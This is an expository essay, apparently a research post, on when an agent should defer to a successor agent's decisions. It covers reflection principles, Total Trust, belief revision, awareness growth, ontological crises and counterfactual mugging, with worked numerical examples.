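A successor is a database expert if it has its parent's prior, remembers everything its parent knew and adds some readings. It judges what a reading supports exactly as the parent would. Talbott's forgetful diner isn't a database expert about dinner, because the later self no longer knows something the earlier self knew. If the successor could also reason further than its parent, it would be an analyst expert as well.

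### Successors that doubt themselves

The derivation of reflection assumed that the successor knows exactly which readings it has and what they support. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its credences are the ones that deserve deference. A person may be modest because she wonders whether she has reacted correctly to complicated evidence, and a machine could be modest if it acted on credences it could not inspect.

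Dorst gives an example in which three engineers, Lois, Mil and Hiedi, have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois's credence that it is safe is 0.5, Mil's is 0.7 and Hiedi's is 0.9. At least one of them has responded to the evidence correctly, but Mil doesn't know who. Like Lois, she is inclined to think the controls don't handle smoothly, but she went up to 0.7 because she respects Hiedi's expertise. If Mil learns that 0.7 was the correct response, she learns that Hiedi was wrong. She then no longer has a reason to lean towards Hiedi, so her credence should fall to 0.6. According to the reflection principle, it should stay at 0.7.

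Reflection fails for every modest expert. Suppose the successor might have the credences ρ, and that ρ assigns only 80% probability to the claim that these are the successor's credences. When the parent supposes that this claim is true, it assigns the claim 100%. The parent's credences on that supposition therefore can't match ρ about everything, as reflection requires.

### The unmarked clock

Adam Elga studied a case of this kind in 2013, in which someone glancing at an unmarked clock can read the hand only to within one position. Dorst's version of the clock has 12 positions instead of 60. If the hand is at 2 when the successor glances at the clock, the successor has a credence of 1/3 in each of positions 1, 2 and 3.

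If the parent learns that the successor divides its credence equally between 1, 2 and 3, the parent should be certain that the hand is at 2, because only that position produces these credences. Under Reflection, the parent's credence that the hand is at 2 would be 1/3.

The successor doesn't draw this conclusion itself, because it can't tell exactly what its own credences are. Elga's solution is to give it this information before deferring to it. His *new reflection principle* is

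P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A | Q = ρ)

When the parent supposes that the successor's credences are ρ, it should adopt the credences the successor would have after learning that its credences were ρ. The parent then treats the successor like the specialist who needs to hear what is in the file. If the successor that divides its credence between 1, 2 and 3 learned that it had these credences, it would become certain of 2, which is what the parent believes.

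But the successor has to act without being told. In the case of the 60-position clock, it is always 2/3 confident of the wrong answer to whether the position is odd or even, so it loses its bets on this. The parent knows this in advance, yet the new reflection principle still holds. Elga designed the principle to allow for the clock. Dorst considers this a mistake, and he is clearly right that the principle is too weak for a parent deciding whether to hand over a choice.

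Making the successor more confident of the middle position doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that when the hand is at 2, the successor has a credence of 0.8 in 2 and 0.1 in each of 1 and 3, and similarly for other positions. It now wins its bets on odd and even. But somebody could offer it a bet that pays $10 if the hand is at 1 or 3, loses $1 if it is at 2, and loses $100 anywhere else:

| Hand | Successor's estimate of the bet | Decision | Result |
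|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × $10 − 0.1 × $1 − 0.1 × $100 = −$2.10 | Decline | $0 |
| 2 | 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $1 = $1.20 | Accept | −$1 |
| 3 | 0.8 × $10 − 0.1 × $1 − 0.1 × $100 = −$2.10 | Decline | $0 |

The successor declines at every other position too, so it accepts the bet only when the bet loses. When the hand is at 2, the successor is certain that the hand isn't at 4. But it thinks the hand might be at 3, in which case it wouldn't be certain of this, so it isn't certain that it is certain. Dorst and colleagues point out that an expert worth deferring to on every decision must be certain that it is certain whenever it is certain of something. Geanakoplos's condition of knowing that you know is the same requirement for agents that rule worlds in or out.

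### Total Trust

Modesty doesn't always make a successor unfit to decide. Here are two successors for the original coin decision, where acting pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and not acting pays $20. Each successor knows how its credences depend on the coin, so being unsure of the coin makes it unsure of its own credences.

| Successor | Credence in heads if the coin is heads | Credence in heads if the coin is tails | When it acts | Parent expects |
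|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | Only on heads | $35 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | Only on tails | $15 |

The first successor earns as much as one with a perfect sensor, although the parent violates reflection. If the parent learned that this successor's credence in heads was 0.9, it would be certain of heads.

The second successor does as badly as possible, but it passes two of the tests above. It satisfies the new reflection principle, because either successor would work out how the coin landed if it learned its own credences. It also satisfies the averaged form of reflection, because its credences of 0.2 and 0.8 average to the parent's 0.5. The first successor's credences average to 0.55, so it fails the averaged form even though it is the better successor.

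Dorst and colleagues propose a principle that gives the right answer for both. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on the state of the world, such as a payoff or a temperature. Write E_P(X) for the parent's estimate of X, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by the parent's credences, and E_Q(X) for the successor's estimate. *Total Trust* is the requirement that, for every quantity X and every number t,

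E_P(X | E_Q(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

The parent should defer only if learning that the successor's estimate is at least t would make its own estimate at least t, for any amount t. For example, suppose acting pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. One successor estimates the payoff at $46 on heads and $18 on tails. If the parent learns that this estimate is at least $46, it is certain of heads and expects $50, which satisfies the condition. Another successor estimates the payoff at $18 on heads and $42 on tails. If the parent learns that this estimate is at least $42, it is certain of tails and expects only $10, which violates the condition.

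The words "at least" allow for modesty, because when the parent learns the successor's estimate, it may learn something the successor doesn't know. Reflection requires this extra information to make no difference, whereas Total Trust allows the parent's estimate to move further in the same direction, as it does here from $46 to $50. Applying the principle to −X shows that if the parent learns that the successor's estimate is at most t, the parent's own estimate must also be at most t.

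### Why Total Trust is equivalent to handing over decisions

Dorst and colleagues prove that a parent satisfies Total Trust if and only if, for every list of options, it expects letting the successor choose to turn out at least as well as picking any option itself.

One half of the proof shows that a parent that violates Total Trust has a decision it shouldn't hand over. Suppose the parent's estimate of X, given that the successor's estimate is at least t, is less than t. Suppose also that the successor must choose between a gamble that pays X and a fixed sum slightly less than t. If the sum is close enough to t, the successor takes the gamble exactly when its estimate is at least t. But in those cases, the parent thinks the fixed sum is worth more. In all other cases the successor takes the fixed sum, so the parent would rather choose the fixed sum itself.

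The other half is easy if there are only two options, X and Y. The successor chooses X when its estimate of X − Y is at least zero. By Total Trust, the parent's estimate of X − Y is then at least zero too, so the parent also considers X at least as good as Y. The same argument applies when the successor chooses Y.

With more options, the successor's reasons for choosing one of them no longer come down to a single comparison. The proof therefore looks at the *gap* for each option, which is what that option would pay minus what the successor's own choice will pay. A modest successor can think that a gap is positive because it isn't sure what its credences are, and so isn't sure what it will choose. Suppose Total Trust holds, but the parent expects some option to beat the successor's choices. Leaving aside ties, which need separate treatment, the argument runs as follows:

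1. The parent's estimate of that option's gap is positive. By Total Trust, the successor's estimate of it must be positive in at least one state of the world, since otherwise the parent's couldn't be.
2. Look at the successor's estimates of every gap in every state, and let m be the largest. Suppose it belongs to option O. In that state the successor must choose O, because if it preferred another option, the gap for that option would be even larger than m.
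3. The same is true of every state in which the successor's estimate of O's gap is m. In all of them the successor chooses O, so the actual gap is zero. But by Total Trust, the parent's estimate of the gap in those states is at least m, which is more than zero. This is a contradiction.

Neither half depends on predicting what the successor will do in a particular state, so a parent can use the theorem and still respect the Vingean principle.

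### Why it isn't enough to trust probabilities

Total Trust is hard to check because it covers every quantity. Dorst's earlier principle, *Trust*, covers only probabilities. It requires that if the successor's credence in A is at least t, the parent's credence in A is at least t, and that the same holds for credences in A given any other proposition B. Dorst conjectured that the parent satisfies Trust exactly when it wants to hand over every decision to the successor.

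Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three possible states. A bet pays $29 in the first state, loses $3 in the second and $13 in the third.

| Actual state | Parent's credence in it | Successor's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 | Successor's estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | $6.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | $0.30 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | $0.60 |

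This parent satisfies Trust, but the successor accepts the bet in every state, and the parent would rather decline because its own estimate of the bet is 0.17 × $29 − 0.56 × $3 − 0.27 × $13 = −$0.26. Trust allows this because it considers one probability at a time, while the bet's value depends on a particular mixture of three. The parent does violate Total Trust, since the successor's estimate is always at least $0.30 and the parent's is negative.

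Dorst and colleagues also found a way to check Total Trust without going through every quantity. First, the parent's credences must be a weighted average of the credences the successor might have. The parent in the table fails this condition. Second, each set of credences the successor might have must be an average of what the successor would believe if it learned that those were its credences and the other sets it thinks it might have.

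In the coin example, the first successor meets these conditions. Its credence on heads is 0.9, which lies between 1 (what it would believe if it knew its own credence) and 0.2 (its credence on tails). Its credence on tails lies between 0 and 0.9, and the parent's credence of 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The second successor fails because its credence on heads is 0.2, which doesn't lie between 1 and 0.8.

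A parent with a credence of 0.95 in heads shouldn't hand over every decision even to the first successor. Suppose leaving things alone paid $47. The successor would always leave things alone, because it never expects acting to pay more than $46, but the parent expects acting to pay $48.

### Accuracy is a weaker test than it looks

A parent might try to justify deferring by showing that the successor's credences are more accurate than its own. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the successor's estimates to be more accurate on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy, so doing better on one measure isn't enough. A measure is reasonable if every agent expects its own estimate to do better on it than any other fixed number.

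One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a parent is 80% confident that a machine is working and 10% confident in each of two faults. The successor will identify either fault with certainty. If the machine is working, though, its credence in each fault will be 0.2. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For the proposition that the machine has a fault, the parent expects these scores, where lower is better:

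- its own credence of 0.2: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- the successor's credence: 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.128

The successor does better, and the parent expects it to do better by this measure on every other quantity too. Now suppose a ticket costs 30¢ and pays $1 if there is a fault. The successor's credence in a fault is always at least 0.4, so it always buys the ticket, which the parent thinks is worth only 20¢. The successor got its good average score by doing very well on faulty machines, but that doesn't help with this decision, which depends on how likely it thinks a fault is when the machine is working.

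### Deferring on some questions only

People usually defer to others only on particular subjects. They trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A parent can similarly let its successor make only those decisions whose payoffs depend on the answer to a particular question, such as how a coin landed.

This is easier to justify than handing over everything. Suppose, in another example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, that the successor's sensor shows how the coin landed half the time and is blank otherwise. When it is blank, the successor has a credence of 0.6 in heads for no good reason. The successor knows its own credences, so it isn't modest. The parent violates reflection because it would keep its own credence at 0.5 after learning that the successor's is 0.6.

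Even so, the parent should let this successor make any decision that depends only on the coin. If leaving things alone pays $32, for example, the successor acts when it sees heads and leaves things alone when it sees tails. When the sensor is blank, it acts, since its estimate of acting is $34. The parent's estimate of acting is then $30, so it expects

¼ × $50 + ¼ × $32 + ½ × $30 = $35.50

The parent could get only $32 by choosing without the sensor's reading. If it defers to the successor, it loses $1 on average because of the successor's bias, but it gains more than that from the sensor.

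The parent shouldn't extend this authority to decisions that also depend on whether the sensor is blank. If somebody offers a 55¢ ticket that pays $1 on heads and is available only when the sensor is blank, the successor will buy it and the parent expects to lose 5¢. Dorst and colleagues prove that a parent that wants to hand over every decision about one question must satisfy a version of Total Trust limited to that question. They conjecture that the converse also holds.

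## What does it take for the successor's knowledge to extend the parent's?

The derivation of the reflection principle assumed that the successor keeps all of the parent's beliefs and adds some sensor readings. This extension assumption is easy to satisfy if the parent was right about everything and had considered every possibility. But a parent builds a successor with sensors because the parent's own knowledge may be incomplete, and what the successor finds may conflict with the parent's beliefs.

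What counts as extending the parent's knowledge depends on how the agents represent knowledge. A successor that reasons by proof adds true sentences to the parent's axioms, while one that reasons with credences conditionalizes the parent's prior on more detailed evidence. Neither definition covers an observation that the parent lacks the concepts to describe.

### When a true reading contradicts an axiom

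Suppose the parent's axioms include "if the coin landed heads, acting pays $50", but the people running the bet have cut the prize to $5. The successor sees heads, acts and receives $5. Its sensors work perfectly, so they add "I received $5" to its knowledge. But the successor can also deduce from its axioms that it received $50, and therefore not $5.

It can now prove any sentence Q it likes:

1. "I received $5" is true, so at least one of "I received $5" and Q is true.
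2. "I received $5" is false, so Q must be the true one.

Q could be "giving all the money away is safe". Both steps are valid, so a proof checker accepts them. A successor that acts only on proofs of safety now has such a proof for every action.

If a successor gets a false sentence from its parent, a better sensor won't help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's induction excludes this case by assuming that the axioms are true.

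### Giving up a belief

To recover, the successor has to drop a belief, and logic doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black, so at least one entry has to go. If the database's owner gives up the first entry, he must still decide how much of it to keep. He could believe that all European swans except this one are white, or only that all except some Swedish ones are.

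The standard theory of such changes comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. It separates three operations:

- *Expansion* adds a sentence and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision* adds a sentence and removes what conflicts with it, by first contracting to remove its negation and then expanding.

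Alchourrón and colleagues contract a theory by finding its largest subsets that don't imply the unwanted sentence, selecting the best of these, and keeping only the sentences that the selected subsets share. The swan database has four such subsets, each missing one entry. If the best one leaves out the claim about swans, the other three entries remain. If the owner can't choose between dropping that claim and dropping "the bird is a swan", he has to drop both.

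Logic alone can't determine which subsets are best. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that an agent would usually keep a law of nature and give up a single observation. Agents that start with the same beliefs but rank them differently can reach different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

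A parent that checks only what its successor believes would therefore miss which beliefs the successor would give up when faced with a contradiction. The parent's safety proof covers only expansion, which leaves every earlier proof intact, but contraction may remove a sentence that the safety argument needed. The parent also accepts its own axioms, so if it assumes that the sensors add only true sentences, it can prove that no reading will ever contradict those axioms. It can then prove that even a bad rule for handling contradictions is harmless, because it can prove that the successor will never use it.

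The designer has to choose this rule on other grounds. The designer could make the successor stop acting when it finds a contradiction, though it may act on a bad proof first. The designer could also protect the parent's axioms. David Makinson's *screened revision*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, marks some beliefs as a core and rejects any input that conflicts with them. With the parent's axioms in the core, the successor's theory would always extend the parent's, but the successor would keep expecting $50 after any number of $5 payments.

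Whichever rule the designer picks, the successor should store its basic beliefs separately from their consequences. Every contradictory theory implies every sentence in the language, so nobody could find the error from the full set of consequences. If two basic beliefs conflict, the list of basic beliefs stays intact, and the successor can repair it by deleting one of the two.

### The same prior on a finer partition

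An agent with credences can change its mind without discarding any knowledge. If the coin sensor is right 90% of the time and shows "tails", the successor's credence in heads falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The parent already believed that heads had a probability of 0.1 *given* a "tails" reading, so the two agents don't contradict each other.

In probabilistic terms, the successor extends the parent's knowledge if it conditions the same prior on a finer partition. One partition is finer than another if it splits some of the other's members and merges none. A parent with no sensor can't tell any possibilities apart, so its partition has a single member. One coin sensor splits that member into two, and a second sensor makes four.

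A successor with a different prior can draw sound conclusions from the same readings and still disappoint its parent. Suppose it starts with a credence of only 2% in heads, or odds of 1 to 49, and uses the sensor with 90% accuracy. A "heads" reading is nine times as likely after heads as after tails, so it raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 16%. At that credence, acting is worth about $16, so the successor leaves things alone even when the sensor shows "heads", and always earns $20. The parent expected $30 from acting without the sensor, and $33 from a successor that shared its prior.

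The successor acts only when its credence in heads is above 25%, so its starting credence affects its behaviour as follows:

| Successor's starting credence in heads | When it acts | Parent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 3.6% | Never | $20 |
| About 3.6% to 75% | Only on "heads" | $33 |
| Above 75% | Always | $30 |

For this bet, the successor's prior can be far from the parent's 50% without costing anything, but how far depends on the payoffs. If leaving things alone paid $40, the acceptable range would be 25% to about 96%. A parent that doesn't know which decisions will come up can't rely on such a margin.

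### Will more evidence remove the disagreement?

A second sensor of the same accuracy, with independent errors, would shrink the gap between the pessimistic successor and one with the parent's prior from $13 to $1.80. Two "heads" readings raise the pessimistic successor's credence from 2% to about 62%, so it acts when both sensors show "heads". By the parent's estimate, this is worth $32.10, compared with $33.90 for a successor that has the parent's prior and both sensors.

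In their 1962 paper *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about when two agents' predictions converge. Suppose the parent and successor conditionalize on the same growing series of readings, and the successor gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the parent. Then the parent is certain that the successor's predictions of later readings will converge to those the parent would make from the same evidence.

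The theorem doesn't establish how long this will take. A successor that started with a one-in-a-million credence in heads would need six "heads" readings in a row before it acted, and the bet might be over by then.

The theorem's condition is also stricter than it looks, because "everything" includes claims about endless series of readings. Suppose the parent is certain that a machine's tosses will come up heads exactly 60% of the time in the long run, while the successor spreads its credence smoothly over every frequency from 0% to 100%. The successor then gives a frequency of exactly 60% a probability of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though neither agent has ruled out any finite series of tosses.

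The parent and successor can also agree about which readings to expect but disagree about what they mean. Suppose the sensor reads the same coin over and over. The parent thinks each reading has a 90% chance of being right, the successor thinks it has a 90% chance of being wrong, and both start with a credence of 0.5 in heads. They then make the same predictions about the readings, because both expect either about 90% or about 10% to be "heads" and consider these equally likely. But after 90 "heads" readings out of 100, the parent would be almost certain of heads, while the successor would be almost certain of tails. The parent therefore expects this successor to act on the wrong side of the coin nearly always and earn about $15.

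The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents will converge on the truth. The parent's certainty is only probability 1 under its own prior, and both agents may have ruled out what is actually happening.

### Readings with a prior probability of zero

Suppose the parent is certain that the sensor will show either "heads" or "tails", and one day it shows "edge". The rule for conditionalizing divides by the probability of the evidence, which here is zero. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* states the rule only for evidence with a positive probability and leaves open how an agent should respond to anything else.

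Good's theorem doesn't help either, because its sum leaves out readings with probability zero, so a successor programmed to give away $1 million when it reads "edge" has the same expected utility as one programmed to call an engineer. The logical parent had the same problem, since it could prove that any rule for contradictions was harmless.

The parent can avoid this by giving "edge" some probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the plan to give away $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000, and the parent will reject it.

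The parent can assign a probability of zero to something it hasn't ruled out. If a thermometer reported temperatures to infinitely many decimal places, every exact value might have a probability of zero, but one of them would come up. Mathematicians can define conditional probabilities for such cases, and real thermometers round their readings anyway.

### Possibilities the parent never considered

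A parent that has never imagined a coin landing on its edge has no credence in "edge" at all, unlike a parent that has considered the possibility and given it a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson call the discovery of previously unimagined possibilities *awareness growth*.

They illustrate it with someone deciding whether to see a foreign film. She first considers whether it will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that the language could be easy or difficult. This is *refinement*, since it splits possibilities she already had. If she realizes instead that the film could be a drama, that is *expansion*, because her list of genres was incomplete. This is a new sense of the term, since a logical expansion adds a sentence to a theory and so leaves fewer possibilities open, whereas this one adds possibilities.

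The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. Write P for the agent's credences before the discovery and P⁺ for those after it. As Steele and Stefánsson state the rule, for any two basic propositions A and B that exclude each other and had positive credence,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

If the filmgoer thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, she should still think so after thinking of dramas. The word "basic" excludes negations, such as "not French". Without this restriction, the ratio of her credences in "thriller" and "not a thriller" would have to stay the same, so her credence in a thriller couldn't fall when she gave some credence to dramas.

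The rule keeps something of the parent's prior, but Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that it doesn't fully determine the new credences. Suppose the successor realizes, before it has any reading, that the coin could land on its edge, and that acting would then lose $100. Heads and tails must remain equally likely. If the credence in "edge" is e, acting is worth

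(1 − e) × $30 − e × $100 = $30 − $130e

This is less than $20 if e is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. One successor could settle on 5% for e and act, while another settles on 10% and leaves things alone, and both would have followed the rule. The parent can't say which has extended its beliefs correctly, because it had no beliefs about the edge.

### Objections to keeping the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent may have good reason to change even the ratios. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely relative to their being merely good friends, because planning a party would explain what you saw. This changes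 the ratio between two possibilities you had already considered.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. You are about to toss a fair ten-pence piece, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of heads, tails and a lion. Then you discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Reverse Bayesianism requires heads to remain as likely as tails, and also as likely as a lion. Tails and a lion must then be equally likely, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge. The sensible response is to keep heads and tails at 0.5 and lower the credence in a lion, which changes the old ratio of heads to a lion.

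The rule's defenders can reply that their own models exclude such cases. In Karni and Vierø's framework, for instance, the states that an expansion adds are always incompatible with the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is sound within these models but deny that rationality requires it in general. In their view, awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities and so changes how each proposition relates to the others, which leaves no general way to tell which credences the discovery affects. A parent that tells its successor to "keep my beliefs and add to them" has therefore given an incomplete instruction, because the successor still has to decide which beliefs to keep.

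In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by splitting awareness growth into two stages. An agent first revises its picture of what is possible, then extends its credences to that picture. With the ten-pence piece, the agent would first have to work out that "tails" and "a lion" are no longer equivalent.

Other proposals relax the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the original model so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to consider possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate priors and uses the one it is most confident in. After a discovery, it updates them all by reverse Bayesianism, along with its confidence in each, and may then be most confident in a different prior. An observer who sees only the credences in use would then think the agent had broken the rule. A successor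 built this way could abandon its parent's prior altogether.

### Deferring to an agent with more concepts

If the parent can't tell the successor how to respond to new possibilities, perhaps it can trust the successor's response. Steele and Stefánsson's *awareness reflection* principle, from a 2021 book, takes this approach. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, summarizes it as deferring to a version of yourself that has conceived of more possibilities. It resembles the ordinary reflection principle, except that the later self is also more aware.

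The parent can apply this principle without knowing what the new possibilities are, as long as it can state the question. Suppose it is 90% confident that a bridge design is safe, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a more aware successor will think of some flaw and lower this to 30%. Otherwise, it expects the successor to stay at 90%. The parent should then already be only ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 30% = 70% confident. It still needs an estimate of how often such flaws turn up, which the principle doesn't provide.

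Clifton takes the idea further with *Ideal Reflection*. He imagines an ideal agent that has your evidence but reasons far better and considers a nearly complete set of hypotheses. Under this principle, you should expect X to be greater than Y if and only if you expect the ideal agent's estimate of X to be greater than its estimate of Y. He states the principle as a comparison because people often can't put numbers on their expectations. Clifton originally proposed it to make sense of how people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were an objective fact.

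He acknowledges that it isn't clear what makes an agent ideal, and that different ways of idealizing the same person might lead to different agents. He also says that thinking about everything the ideal agent would consider might leave you with no definite view about which option is better.

The successor a parent can build also differs from the ideal agent, which has the same evidence as the parent. The successor has more evidence but may reason badly. Ideal Reflection gives the parent a reason to defer to the successor only if the parent has grounds to think the successor's estimates are close to those an ideal agent would make from the same readings.

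### Translating the goal

New concepts can also make it unclear whether the parent and successor share a goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, so its utility function would no longer determine which states are better. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

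Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about the world, and an input is only a proxy for it. An agent with such a goal might also manipulate its own inputs, as the delusion box illustrates.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The method looks for a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the agent can value each new state by its old counterpart. A new state may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. The method also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both so that either model can stand in for the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its current state into the old model, predict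 the result there, and translate back. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. The method picks the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch between these predictions that it can find.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of his program was this map:

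| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position has a utility of 0, as most people would expect. The translation would be less intuitive for some other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand at position 2, the new middle position would have a utility of about 0.5. The agent would then accept the middle for certain over a slightly less than even chance of reaching position 2, a trade-off that its original goal didn't specify.

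De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he leaves the problem of replacing sensors to others. In the corridor, the two ends are easy to match because the agent sees the same thing there under both models. A parent that gives its successor new sensors can't rely on such matching observations.

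### What a parent can endorse without a list of readings

Good's theorem applies to a partition that the parent knows in advance. If the parent can't list every reading, it can list the ones it has thought of and group the rest under "anything else". It can then build a successor that chooses the best action on any listed reading and otherwise takes the action the parent would have chosen blind, without seeing the reading. On the listed readings, this successor does at least as well as the blind choice, by the argument for Good's theorem, and on the rest it does equally well because it makes the same choice. So the parent can endorse this successor over acting blind without knowing what the unlisted readings are, how likely they are, or what they mean.

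This guarantee is modest. If the coin lands on its edge and acting loses $100, the successor acts and loses the money even if it can see what is about to happen. The parent would have lost it too, so the comparison still holds.

A more cautious parent could tell the successor to leave things alone on any unlisted reading. The parent then needs to know roughly how common these readings are. Suppose they occur with probability p, independently of how the coin landed, and the sensor is otherwise 90% accurate. The successor is then worth (1 − p) × $33 + p × $20, which is at least $30 if p is at most about 23%.

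Both designs waste what the successor learns from its most surprising readings. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a forum post, suggests an approach that might limit this loss. If larger considerations tend to come to mind earlier, an agent can calculate a point after which any further one is unlikely to reverse its decision. This may work for possibilities the parent could discover by thinking longer, but it is much less convincing for those only a new sensor would reveal, since their size doesn't make them easier to think of.

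To make use of surprising readings, the parent has to let the successor respond to them with its own judgment. It can do so without understanding the successor's reasons if both agents can still express the payoff. For example, a patient can accept a surgeon's estimate that an operation will add five years to her life without knowing what the scan showed. She needs a version of Total Trust limited to years of life. A record of how earlier estimates turned out could support that trust, although it is weaker evidence for cases unlike those it contains.

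The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* models agents that can revisit their commitments when their awareness grows, but takes the right prior for each state of awareness as given. A parent can likewise leave the new prior to its successor and judge the results in dollars or years. This doesn't work if the parent's goal is about atoms and the successor no longer believes in them. Someone would then have to translate the goal into the successor's physics, and the parent would have to approve the translation while understanding only its own physics.

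## When would a parent rather the successor ignored what it sees?

A successor can have an accurate sensor, update correctly and share its parent's goal, and the parent may still prefer that it act as if it had seen nothing. In most known cases, this is because someone else's behaviour depends on whether the successor has the information or on what it would do with it. Good's theorem excludes these cases because it assumes that each payoff depends only on the state of the world and the action taken in that state. In the other known cases, the parent dislikes risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow for.

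### Paying after the coin has landed

The best-known example is *counterfactual mugging*. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a being called Omega can predict the successor perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the successor for $10. On tails, Omega gives the successor $100 if the successor would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The successor knows these rules.

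| Policy | Heads | Tails | Parent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $100 | ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the parent wants a successor that will pay. Suppose it instead builds one that updates on the result. If the coin lands heads, the successor becomes certain of heads, compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Omega can foresee this, so the successor would get nothing on tails either, and the parent expects $0 from building it.

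The parent and successor agree about all the facts, including that paying loses $10 if the coin lands heads. But the parent still counts the tails case, in which being the kind of agent that pays on heads earns $100, while the successor has ruled that case out. Good's proof works by choosing the best action for each observation separately, but here the payoff on tails depends on what the successor would do on heads.

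*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the puzzle with larger sums. Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov describes two conflicting intuitions, that handing over money seems absurd once the coin has landed and nothing good will follow, and that anyone would have agreed to the deal beforehand. He notes that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. In his puzzle it's too late for that, because Omega explains the game only after the toss.

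A parent that knows about the game can arrange such a contract before switching on the successor. With the smaller sums, a $20 penalty for refusing is enough. The successor then pays because it would rather lose $10 than $20, even though it updates in the ordinary way.

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. If they are right with probability q, a successor that pays gets the $100 on tails with probability q, and one that refuses gets it with probability 1 − q. Paying is worth $50q − $5 on average and refusing $50 − $50q, so the parent prefers a successor that pays if q is above 0.55, which a fairly good judge of character might achieve.

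### Choosing what the prior recommends

Wei Dai proposed a way of making decisions that pays Omega without a contract, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It became known as *updateless decision theory*. An updating agent that gets reading o picks the action a with the highest value of

E_P(payoff | the reading is o and I do a)

An updateless agent picks the action with the highest value of

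E_P(payoff | my response to o is a)

Both formulas use the agent's prior, P, but only the first conditions on having received o. When the coin lands heads, the first formula gives −$10 for paying and $0 for refusing. The second gives $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the updateless agent pays.

An updateless successor remembers and believes what it observes. It uses the observation to know which response it is choosing, so it would never hand over $10 on tails. But it ignores the usual implication of the observation, that the other cases no longer matter. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximizing the total welfare of one's possible selves, where the self that sees heads gives up $10 so that the self that sees tails can have $100.

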